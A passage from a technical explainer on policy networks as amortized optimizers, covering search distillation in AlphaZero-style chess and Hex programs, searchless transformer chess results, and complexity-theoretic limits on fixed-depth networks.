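$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)}{Z(s)}$$

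where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi_0 \exp(Q/\alpha) = Z\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \alpha \log Z(s) - \alpha \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(a|s) \,\|\, \pi^*(a|s)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The second term is the loss from using any other policy.

In the nine-square maze, the exit is four steps from square 1 by way of square 2, and at least six by way of square 4. The values of $Q$ are therefore −4 and −6. With an even prior and $\alpha = 1$, the ideal policy moves to square 2 with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4} + e^{-6})$, or 0.88. A lower temperature brings this probability closer to 1. A network that outputs 0.7 instead has a KL divergence of 0.12 from the ideal policy, so its objective, which is measured in steps, is 0.12 lower.

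A searcher could compute $Q$ for each action and apply the formula. A policy network receives only the state and estimates $\pi^*$ in one pass, much as an encoder estimates a posterior. Marino and colleagues therefore describe policy networks trained with this kind of penalty as amortized optimizers.

Both gaps can occur in learned policies. A robot's actions are often continuous quantities, such as the torque at each joint, and its policy is usually a bell curve over them. If two very different torques are equally good, one bell curve cannot represent both, so there is an approximation gap. A chess policy that outputs a separate probability for every legal move can represent any distribution over those moves, so its entire loss relative to $\pi^*$ is an amortization gap. But $\pi^*$ is only as good as the $Q$ it uses, and neither gap measures errors in $Q$.

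### Letting the network revise its answer

Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never uses the cost function after training, and semi-amortized if it does. The straight line in the worked example is fully amortized, and the line followed by a gradient step is semi-amortized. Amos limits the tutorial to continuous problems because methods based on derivatives often don't work for discrete choices such as chess moves. AlphaZero is comparable to a semi-amortized model, but it chooses among discrete moves and uses tree search instead of gradient steps.

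Iterative amortization replaces the fixed rule for taking steps with a learned one. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, proposed it as a way to close the amortization gap in autoencoders, and the 2021 paper applied it to policies. An ordinary policy network maps the state to $\lambda$, the mean and variance of the action distribution. The iterative network starts from a standard guess and repeatedly applies

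$$\lambda \leftarrow f_\phi(s, \lambda, \nabla_\lambda J)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\lambda J$ gives the direction in which a small change to $\lambda$ would raise the objective. The network learns to turn the gradient into a good step, and usually takes five steps before each action.

Marino, Piché and colleagues compared the two designs on eight tasks with simulated robots, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, with five training runs per design. Both used soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm that also trains networks to estimate $Q$. The iterative policy earned at least as much reward as the direct one on every task. Generic optimizers needed over ten times as many iterations as the iterative policy to reach a comparable objective value.

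The team also estimated the amortization gap by taking a policy's output in 100 states and improving it with 100 gradient steps. The iterative policies had smaller gaps on average, but even the direct policies' gaps were small compared with the objective. In one state of the hopper task, the objective varied only between about 330 and 334 over the range of actions the team plotted.

Closing the amortization gap at test time hardly improved performance. The extended version of *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* reports that 50 extra gradient steps per action did not noticeably change the reward direct policies earned. When the iterative policies took ten steps instead of five, their gap shrank, but two of the simulated robots did slightly worse. The optimizer maximized a learned estimate of $Q$, and some actions it found scored well only because the estimate was wrong. During training,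 iterative policies also inflated these estimates more than direct policies did, so the team had to make the estimates more pessimistic.

The benefit came mainly during training, when an agent learns from the results of the actions it tries. Part of the benefit came from variety, because an iterative policy that starts from different guesses can find several good actions, while a direct policy settles on one. With a more flexible family of distributions, direct policies caught up with iterative ones on two tasks but not on a third, which suggests that more accurate optimization also helped.

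An iterative policy can also switch to a new way of estimating $Q$. The team trained a policy with one estimator, then gave it another that used a learned model of the robot's movements. It immediately performed as well as an agent trained with the model from the start. A direct policy cannot do this, because it does not receive $Q$ as an input. In Wentworth's terms, the iterative policy is at least partly retargetable. However, both estimates were for the same task, so the experiment does not show that the policy could pursue a different goal.

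### In-context learning as a single step

Given several pairs of questions and answers and then a new question, a language model may work out the pattern and apply it without any change to its weights. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Iterative Amortized Inference*, treat this in-context learning as amortized learning. Ordinary training would fit a new model to the examples, whereas in-context learning produces an answer in one forward pass through a network already trained on many such tasks.

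They built an iterative version that reads a batch of up to 100 examples, makes a prediction, and revises it with each further batch. With one step, this is ordinary in-context learning. The table shows how often the model misclassified images from new tasks.

| Training tasks | Test tasks | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 24.9% | 12.4% | 9.7% |
| Digits | Clothing | 31.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% |
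| Clothing | Clothing | 22.8% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs | 43.0% | 13.3% | 12.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.4% | 15.0% | 15.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, and on CIFAR-10 the next five made results slightly worse. Each step reads a new batch, so the ten-step model sees more examples as well as computing for longer, and the table does not separate the effects of the two. Mittal and colleagues present reading in batches partly as a way to save compute. The compute a transformer needs for one pass grows with the square of the number of examples, so ten passes over 100 examples each together take a tenth as much as one pass over 1,000.

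In a different set-up, the network had to output the parameters of a simple predictor. A single pass reached a loss of about 16 in 0.05 seconds. Adam, a standard optimizer, started from random parameters and still had a loss of 112 after 100 steps, which took about 0.4 seconds. When time is short, an amortized answer can therefore be better than one from direct optimization. This is consistent with the definition of the amortization gap, which compares the network's answer with the best possible one, not with the result of an optimizer stopped early.

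### Which losses can scale remove?

An amortized answer can fall short because the network lacks capacity, because training did not find the best weights, or because the problem is unlike those the network trained on. Larger networks, longer training and more data do not help equally with all three.

Scaling up most reliably reduces the loss caused by limited capacity. Replacing the straight line with a curve removes the whole loss of 2/9, and wider encoders had smaller gaps on the images they trained on. Some loss may remain on some problems, because results in complexity theory suggest that a fixed number of layers cannot carry out every long computation, however wide the layers are.

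Imperfect training is a separate source of error. If training had stopped when the line's constant answer was 1/3, the mean cost would have been 1/3, with 2/9 due to the straight line and 1/9 due to stopping early. More training would remove that 1/9. A larger network can also be harder to train, so its extra capacity is useful only if the training method can exploit it. Mittal and colleagues compared a system that learns only to output the parameters of a fixed predictor with one that also learns the predictor. The second can represent everything the first can, yet on digits, after ten steps and with the same inputs, it misclassified 75.1% of images, while the first misclassified 32.0%. They attribute this to the difficulty of training two parts that must keep adjusting to each other.

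A larger network may not help at all on unfamiliar problems. Suppose the correct answer is $x^2$. The function $f(x) = |x|$ is perfect on −1, 0 and 1, but at $x = 2$ it returns 2 instead of 4, for a loss of 4. No amount of training on the original three problems would expose the mistake, but adding $x = 2$ to the training data would. Using the loss function at $x = 2$ would also expose it. A single gradient step of size 1/4 moves the answer from 2 to 3 and reduces the loss to 1.

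The experiments show milder versions of this. After ten steps, the model trained on digits misclassified 24.2% of clothing images, while the one trained on clothing misclassified 17.8%. Broader training data can reduce such losses to the extent that it covers later problems. But it also makes learning harder, and Amos lists too wide a range of problems as a common reason amortization fails. Successful applications usually keep to a narrow range, such as the states one robot encounters in one task.

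Amos adds that amortized methods typically cannot match the accuracy of standard solvers, which matters when an answer has to be nearly exact. The remedy is to check each answer and pass the bad ones to a slower solver. This works well for equations, because substituting the answer back in shows how far off it is. There is no comparably quick way to check that a chess move is the best one.

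## How is search trained into a policy, and how strong is the result?

In chess, a tree search usually finds a better move than the network guiding it would pick alone. The network can then train on the search's results. Researchers call this distillation, or training a network to reproduce the outputs of a stronger or slower system. The improved network can then guide a better search, and the process can repeat.

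### The training loop

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) named this process expert iteration. The expert is a tree search that plans for one position at a time, and the apprentice is a neural network that learns from those plans and generalizes them to other positions. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes expert iteration as a version of approximate policy iteration, a family of methods that repeatedly improve a policy and fit a function to the improved version. The simplest improvement step chooses the best action by looking one action ahead. A tree search looks many actions ahead, so each round can improve the policy more.

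AlphaZero runs this loop from random weights, without any human games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a small program of the same kind that learned chess in two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program plays against itself and runs MCTS before every move, with 300 simulations early in training and 800 later. Random noise in the network's probabilities for the first move of each search makes the search try moves that the network rates poorly. For each position, the program stores each move's share of visits and, once the game is over, the result. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to both, and the new network guides the next games.

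Let $\pi_a$ be the share of visits that move $a$ received and $p_a$ the network's probability for it. Let $z_k$ be 1 for the actual result (win, draw or loss) and 0 for the other two, and let $v_k$ be the network's probability for each result. Leaving out some smaller terms that Braun adds, the loss for one position is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;-\; \sum_k z_k \log v_k$$

The first sum trains the policy. Suppose a position has three legal moves, one each with a knight, a rook and a pawn, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Every evaluation is 0.35 after the knight move, 0.60 after the rook move and 0.55 after the pawn move. If the constant $C$ in AlphaZero's selection formula is 1, then 100 simulations give 20 visits to the knight move, 70 to the rook move and 10 to the pawn move.

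| Move | Network's probability | Value in the search | Visits | Target | Probability after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 0.60 | 0.35 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Rook | 0.30 | 0.60 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Pawn | 0.10 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The policy part of the loss is 1.18 before the update, and would be 0.80 if the network matched the target exactly. The network computes its probabilities from one raw score per move. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is $p_a - \pi_a$, which is 0.40 for the knight, −0.40 for the rook and 0 for the pawn. One gradient step of size 1 lowers the knight's score by 0.40 and raises the rook's by the same amount, which gives the probabilities in the last column and reduces the loss to 0.92. In practice, training changes the weights rather than the scores, and averages over many positions (2,048 in Braun's program).

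The network now ranks the rook move first without searching, but its policy is still weaker than its search. Even if it had copied the target exactly, another 100 simulations with the new probabilities would give the rook move 87 visits instead of 70. As the network improves, its search also improves and stays ahead until searching can no longer improve the policy.

A policy can nevertheless become roughly as strong as the search it first learned from. In *Thinking Fast and Slow*, a network learned to imitate a plain tree search at Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The network then won 87 of 162 games against that search, slightly more than the 81 expected between equal players. But the search also became stronger when the network guided it.

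### What the visit counts approximate

Visit counts may seem an odd training target, since they record how the search spent its time. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that they approximate the solution of an optimization problem. For $N$ simulations and $|A|$ legal moves, the problem is to choose the probabilities $y$ that give

$$\bar\pi = \arg\max_y \left[ \sum_a Q(a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, y) \right], \qquad \lambda_N = C\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

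This resembles the objective for policies as amortized inference, with the network's own policy $p$ as the prior. The KL divergence takes its two arguments in the opposite order, so the solution has a different form. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\alpha$ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$Q(a) + \lambda_N \frac{p(a)}{\bar\pi(a)} = \alpha \quad \text{for every move, so} \quad \bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\, p(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

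Replacing $\bar\pi(a)$ on the left-hand side with the move's share of visits, counting one extra visit for every move, gives AlphaZero's selection score. All moves therefore have the same score at the solution, as *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) also points out. AlphaZero always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that score, so the scores move closer together and the visit shares approach the solution.

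Grill and colleagues show that if the solution stays fixed while the search runs, no visit share differs from it by more than $(|A| - 1)/(|A| + N)$. In the example with three moves and 100 simulations, this limit is about 0.02. The exact solution is 0.20, 0.69 and 0.11, close to the visit shares of 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10. The weight $\lambda_N$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a short search stays near the network's policy and a long one relies more on the values it found.

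The approximation is worse with few simulations. After 10 simulations in the example, the knight move has four visits, the rook move six and the pawn move none. Training on these counts would push the pawn move's probability towards zero, although its value is nearly as high as the rook's. The exact solution, which counts an unvisited move as worth 0, gives the knight move a probability of 0.39, the rook move 0.58 and the pawn move 0.03. Visit counts also react slowly when a search finds a strong continuation late, because changing the shares takes many visits. Grill and colleagues built a variant of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original on Atari games and simulated control tasks, especially with few simulations.

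A policy network trained in this loop is therefore an amortized optimizer, and the search supplies the solutions it learns from.

### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues used a fixed teacher, Stockfish, instead of a loop. Their largest transformer has 270 million weights and learned from the 15.3 billion evaluations described earlier. It was a strong result for a searchless policy in 2024, but newer networks have overtaken it.

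They measured its strength in a tournament where each pair of programs played 400 games. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player who is $D$ points behind has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A player 400 points behind is expected to score about one point for every ten the opponent scores.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
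|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network on every legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Value network on every legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million weights | Scores every legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
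| Stockfish 16, the teacher | Searches 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Searches 1.5 s per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer is 412 Elo points behind its teacher, Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of about 8.5%. The teacher has to search every legal move for the same amount of time, however bad the move is, which takes about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with around 30 legal moves. When Stockfish could divide the 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, it gained another 224 points, which lowers the transformer's expected score to 2.5%.

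Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, allows a cleaner comparison because the same network plays with and without search. Its policy network scored 2292 alone and 2858 with 400 simulations. With that 566-point difference, the policy alone has an expected score of 3.7% against the version with search. The difference for AlphaZero was 693 points. Comparing Leela with the transformer is less clean because they were trained differently and Leela also takes the previous moves of the game as input.

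With 400 simulations, Leela was 559 points stronger than the transformer and took about twice as long. On the team's hardware, Leela needed an average of 116 milliseconds, while the transformer took 57 milliseconds to score the legal moves. Leela's policy network alone needed 4.3 milliseconds.

#### One network with two ratings

The transformer earned its grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, playing blitz, a fast form of chess. When it played almost entirely against other programs on the same site, its rating was 2299, which the team used to fix the scale of the tournament. The 2895 rating does not show that the network overtook its teacher, Stockfish, which was rated 2711, because the network's rating comes from games against humans and Stockfish's from games against programs.

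Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against humans and against programs. Humans often resign lost positions, so the network does not have to finish those games. Few people on Lichess play against programs, so the ratings of humans and programs may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than humans do. Strong players who examined its games found that a single tactical blunder per game could explain most of its losses to programs.

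#### What would close the gap?

Larger networks played better. The network with 9 million weights scored 2025 in the tournament, while those with 136 million and 270 million scored 2259 and 2299. That last, rough doubling in size added 40 points, about a tenth of the remaining gap to the teacher. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap or a different kind of network would be needed.

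In tests on smaller networks, adding layers stopped helping at about 16, and better training data did not help much either. A network trained on Stockfish evaluations of 0.5 seconds each solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% for one trained on 0.05-second evaluations. The quality of Stockfish's evaluations apparently did not limit networks of this size.

The form of the answers mattered more. In one experiment, where all networks learned from the same 40 million examples, those that predicted the value of a move or a position ended up about 250 Elo stronger than one that predicted only Stockfish's best move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the best move alone discards too much information, and that training on probabilities for all the moves would largely close the gap. AlphaZero's visit counts supply such probabilities.

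The network's trouble finishing won games also comes partly from its training target. The team divided winning chances into 128 bands and counted every forced mate as 100%. A mate in three moves and a mate in five therefore have the same target, and so do many other winning moves. In one game the network played a mate in five when a mate in three was available. The slower mate still wins, but each such delay adds a small chance of a mistake. A search that distinguishes short mates from long ones can avoid this. The network also cannot detect when a position has occurred before, so a small program checks whether its next move would cause a draw by repetition.

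### A stronger policy with less computation

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer specifically for chess. Ruoss and colleagues' network receives the board as a line of text, in which opposite corners are far apart even though a bishop can move between them. Chessformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares should influence each other in a given position. For example, it can use information from squares along an open file when processing a rook on that file.

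The version built for playing strength has 191 million weights. It learned from games that Leela played against itself with a search of 600 nodes per move, so its training also relied heavily on search. It can choose a move by evaluating its policy once and taking the most probable move, or by evaluating the position after every legal move and taking the best, which takes about 20 times as much computation.

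| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, one policy evaluation | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer, every legal move evaluated | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, one policy evaluation | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Convolutional Leela network, every legal move evaluated | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |

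With a single policy evaluation, Chessformer was 75 Elo points stronger than the older transformer and used about 1/56 of the computation. Evaluating every legal move added another 92 points. Part of the improvement comes from how the network represents the board. In a test with much smaller networks, the learned relations between squares added 83 points over a standard way of encoding positions.

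These ratings come from a new tournament, in which all the players ran without search. Monroe and colleagues set the older transformer's rating to 2299 to match the earlier tournament, and the other ratings are relative to it. The uncertainty is about 36 points either way. Leela's rating of 2858 with 400 simulations comes from the earlier tournament, so it is only roughly comparable. If the ratings were directly comparable, Leela with search would be 392 points ahead of the stronger version of Chessformer, which would be expected to score about 9.5% against it.

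However, Leela used an earlier network for that search. When Monroe and colleagues put Chessformer inside the full Leela engine, it played over 100 Elo stronger than with a convolutional network of similar size. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks then won several computer tournaments that included Stockfish. Better networks strengthen play both with and without search, so the gap between the two doesn't necessarily shrink.

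### Is imitating search the right goal?

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that copying a search is a poor way to learn to play without one, for two reasons. First, the move the search visits most is not always the best move for a player who cannot search. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player then finds four difficult moves. A program that searches at every turn will probably find them. A searchless policy may miss one and lose, so it might score better with a quieter move. Second, the training positions come from games played with search. The searchless policy makes different mistakes and reaches different positions, some of which its training may barely cover.

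They tried to fix both problems by training the released Chessformer network further on games that it played against itself without search. The reward was the result of the game. A danger of this kind of training is that the policy soon plays only one move in each position and stops discovering better ones. The usual remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over all legal moves, including terrible ones. Miłosz and colleagues instead penalized the policy for dropping moves that the original network considered promising. With $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as the original policy and $\pi_\theta$ as the new one, the penalty is

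$$\beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant. It becomes very large if $\pi_\theta$ gives almost no probability to a move that has a substantial probability under $\pi_{\text{base}}$.

After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on positions with a forced mate in four moves rose from 77% to 81%. The original network solved 99.9% of mates in one and 92.6% of mates in three, but only 58.0% of mates in five. The gains in playing strength were much smaller.

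| Version | All puzzles | Puzzles rated 2400 or higher | Change in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chessformer | 93.9% | 60.0% | – |
| Self-play with a penalty for dropping promising moves | 94.7% | 62.2% | +17 |
| Self-play with an entropy bonus | 94.9% | 62.3% | −6 |
| Training on puzzle solutions | 96.8% | 68.0% | −258 |

The 17 Elo gain is the largest of any version trained by self-play and corresponds to an expected score of about 52% against the original. The margin of error is about 8 Elo, but Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many settings probably exaggerates the gain. They trained each version only once. Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence gave almost the same gain.

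The last row is a control experiment. The team trained the same network directly on solutions to chess puzzles, excluding the test puzzles. It became much better at puzzles but much worse at chess, scoring 22% in 1,000 games against the original. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. The version with the entropy bonus shows a smaller difference between puzzle skill and playing strength, solving slightly more puzzles with no measurable gain in strength.

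Ruoss and colleagues also found that their transformer was 171 Elo weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations in a tournament, although it solved almost as many puzzles (95.4% against 95.6%). Leela's policy network had nearly the same rating as the transformer but solved far fewer puzzles. High puzzle accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence that a policy matches search over a whole game.

Miłosz and colleagues also examined which mistakes the additional training had corrected, using 6,840 puzzle positions where the original network played a wrong move. The right move was the network's second choice in 71% of them. The additional training fixed about 41% of the mistakes where the original network had given the right move a probability above 0.3, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 0.05. A policy learns only from moves it tries, and it rarely tries a move with such a low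 probability.

Tree search can avoid this problem because the bonus for an unvisited move in AlphaZero's formula keeps growing with total visits, so the search eventually tries even moves the network rates very poorly. If such a move turns out well, the search visits it more often, and the visit counts become a new training target. This may be one reason to keep search in training even when the final policy will play without it.

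In the experiment, training for 2,000 steps to correct the imitation mismatch gained at most about 17 Elo, while the gap between the policy and search is probably several hundred Elo. Longer training might gain more.

### How much training replaces how much search?

Braun's program shows how much search can add to a small network. Its network has 6.32 million weights, about a thirtieth as many as Chessformer. Braun tested the program against Stockfish 13, with fixed limits on how many positions Stockfish could examine.

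| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, policy network alone | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The scale depends on a published calibration of Stockfish 13, so these ratings can't be compared with Chessformer's. The first 100 simulations add far more than any later step in the table. Each later row uses ten times as many simulations as the row before it, for a smaller gain. A policy that matched 100 simulations would therefore have closed about half the rating gap to 100,000 simulations.

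One could also use the additional computation for training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game that gets harder as the board gets larger. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their width, depth and training time. All of them trained with a 64-node search tree. He then tested the 9×9 networks with trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

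For each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the compute per move. This held down to a tree with a single node, which amounts to playing from the network without looking at any continuation. At that rate, removing a 64-node search from a network of the same size would require

$$10^{\,\log 64 / \log 15} \approx 34$$

times as much training compute. Removing a 512-node search would require about 200 times as much.

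Whether the longer training is worthwhile depends on how many moves the policy will play. If the original training takes compute $T$ and one forward pass takes $f$, training 34 times as long adds $33T$ once, while keeping the 64-node search adds $63f$ to every move. The two are equal after about $T/(2f)$ moves. For example, if the original training took as much compute as a billion forward passes, the longer training would use less compute in total after about 500 million moves. A policy that serves many users could play that many, but one that plays a few tournaments would not.

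Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could replace each other at such an even rate, since he had expected the same improvement to take much less compute during play than during training. His explanation is that a search has to find a good answer for only one position, while training has to improve the answers for the whole distribution of positions. Amortized inference involves the same tradeoff.

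The rate may not apply to chess. On boards of up to 9×9, Jones's best networks were on par with MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly at those sizes. More training could therefore bring a Hex policy close to perfect play, which search cannot improve. Braun's ratings show that chess programs still gain from search at far larger budgets.

The gain from training also varies by game. In Hex, on boards up to 9×9, tenfold more training compute added about 500 Elo until the networks approached perfect play. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that strength grew significantly more slowly with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles, than in Hex. Replacing search in those two games would take more training than Jones's rate suggests, unless search also helps less there.

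## Are there problems that no fixed network can solve without search?

A large enough fixed network could solve any game of fixed size without search. Such a game has finitely many positions, so someone with unlimited time could work out the best move in each and store them all in the network. But there can be far too many positions to store. A table covering every ten-by-ten maze, with every pair of start and exit, would have about 1.5 × 10^58 entries. The practical question is therefore which problems would need a network of unreasonable width or depth.

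### Unrolling a search into layers

A network can also copy the search itself. Suppose a chess program looks four turns ahead, two for each player, with 30 legal moves at every turn. The tree then ends in 30^4 = 810,000 positions. A network can generate these in four stages, evaluate them all at once and carry the results back, which means taking the maximum or minimum of 30 numbers at each level. The standard units in a network output max(0, x), and they can find the larger of two numbers because

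$$\max(a, b) = a + \max(0, b - a)$$

Five rounds of pairwise comparison reduce 30 numbers to one, so 20 rounds reduce the whole tree to a choice of move.

The network is enormously wide but not very deep. If the evaluator is as large as Chessformer, which has 191 million weights, a plain network with a separate copy of the evaluator for each final position would have about 155 trillion weights. Sharing weights between the copies would save storage, but each move would still take about 6 × 10^15 operations. Looking one turn further adds a few layers and multiplies the width by 30.

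A search program needs far fewer evaluations, because it can use what it has found so far to decide what to examine next. Alpha-beta pruning, the classic method in chess programs, skips moves that cannot affect the result. If it always tries the best move first, it needs only 1,799 evaluations to look four turns ahead. The wide network evaluates every position at once, so it has no earlier results to use in deciding what to skip. It could evaluate positions one after another, as the program does, but it would then need thousands of times as many layers.

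Mazes show the same trade between depth and width on a smaller scale. Value iteration takes one round per step of the route. In a ten-by-ten maze the shortest route never takes more than 99 steps, and each round looks at 360 neighbouring squares in total, so about 36,000 comparisons solve any such maze. A network can finish in seven rounds if it keeps the distances between all pairs of squares and joins routes at a midpoint:

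$$d_{2k}(s,t) = \min_m \big[d_k(s,m) + d_k(m,t)\big]$$

Here $d_k(s,t)$ is the length of the shortest route from $s$ to $t$ with at most $k$ steps. The step limit $k$ doubles each round, from 1 to 128 over seven rounds. But each round tries 100 midpoints for each of 10,000 pairs of squares, so the total is 7 million comparisons, almost 200 times as many.

In the August 2020 discussion of mesa-control, Demski suggested that the smallest possible circuit (a network of simple operations such as AND and OR) for a task would never search, and would do something closer to memorizing a search's output. A commenter replied that a circuit can imitate $T$ steps of any program by unrolling them into roughly $T \log T$ operations, which may be far fewer than a table needs. Demski accepted this and estimated that the two options are about the same size when the search takes exponential time. For faster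 searches, the smallest circuit would run the search. Mazes are an extreme example, since the search takes 36,000 comparisons and the table would need 10^58 entries.

### Boards of every size

Complexity theory studies how the computation a problem requires grows with the size of the input. Ordinary chess has only one size, so theorists consider chess on an n×n board with more pieces. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can win from a given position in this game is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. These hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The same limit applies to choosing moves, because one can turn a hard position into a choice between two moves of which only one wins. No polynomial-time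 policy can therefore play chess perfectly at every board size.

The result needs no unproved assumption, but it requires games that can last exponentially many moves, so it applies only without the fifty-move rule. If games can last only polynomially many moves, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE requires more than polynomial time.

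The theorem might also not apply to a trained policy, because it covers only a single program that handles all board sizes. Engineers could train a separate network for each size, taking as long as they liked, and each network might then contain facts about its board that no fast program could work out. Ruling this out for polynomial-size networks requires assuming that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every EXPTIME problem, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

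Proofs about all possible networks are very hard to find. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discusses the difficulty in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), a post on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. He writes that proving the answer is no would require showing that every possible set of neural network weights fails on a task such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another.

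In November 2026 Anthropic proved a related conjecture, that circuits that can only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible choice of one entry per row with no two in the same column. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, and the proof offers no technique for handling computation in general. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP is still far out of reach. Aaronson (2026) disagreed a day later in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writing that after a week of such results he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

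Some games are computationally hard to analyze even for a single turn. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) lists several examples from a new textbook. Deciding whether the player to move in the board game Settlers of Catan can win on that turn is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems with quickly checkable solutions. Deciding whether a checkers player has a move that forces the opponent to win is also NP-complete. In such games, even a search that looks one turn ahead may take too long.

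### A fixed number of layers

A network's depth also limits what it can compute. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) explains that this depth corresponds to running time on an idealized computer that does as much as possible in parallel.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) studied transformers with a fixed number of layers, in which the precision of every internal number grows with the logarithm of the input length. For example, 11 bits are enough to number the positions in a 2,048-token input, the length GPT-3 could read. They proved that any such transformer can compute only what a polynomial-size circuit of fixed depth can compute with threshold gates. The problems these circuits can solve form the class TC⁰. A threshold gate counts how many of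 its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. A gate that allows at most three 1s, for instance, outputs 0 on the input 110011.

A longer input gives each layer more to do but does not add layers, which is a handicap on problems where each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose the input is a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B hold, then C holds", and the task is to find out whether D follows. A program can apply the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Nobody knows how to carry out long chains of these inferences in a fixed number of parallel steps, and a method for doing so would extend to every problem that can be solved in polynomial time. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of all such problems, then fixed-depth transformers cannot solve this problem or systems of linear equations exactly at every input length.

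A fixed network probably also can't determine whether any route joins two rooms, if corridors can link the rooms in any pattern. This assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than L, the class of problems that a program can solve with very little working memory. The midpoint method needs only seven rounds for a ten-by-ten maze, but it needs one more each time the longest possible route doubles, so any fixed number of layers is too few for it once routes can be long enough.

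For one problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, general planning, the proof that their transformers cannot solve it needs no unproved assumption. The problem gives the preconditions and effects of each action and asks whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal. It is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE. A program can simulate their transformers with a logarithmic amount of memory, and theorists proved long ago that this is too little for some PSPACE problems.

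Most of these limits concern serial computation rather than search. Neither applying rules until nothing new appears nor solving equations by Gauss-Jordan elimination involves comparing alternatives. A program can do both because it can run for as many steps as the input requires. If a transformer fails at them, the cause is too few steps, and adding a search is only one way to provide more. Another is to let the model write out intermediate results and read them back, a case that Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does not cover.

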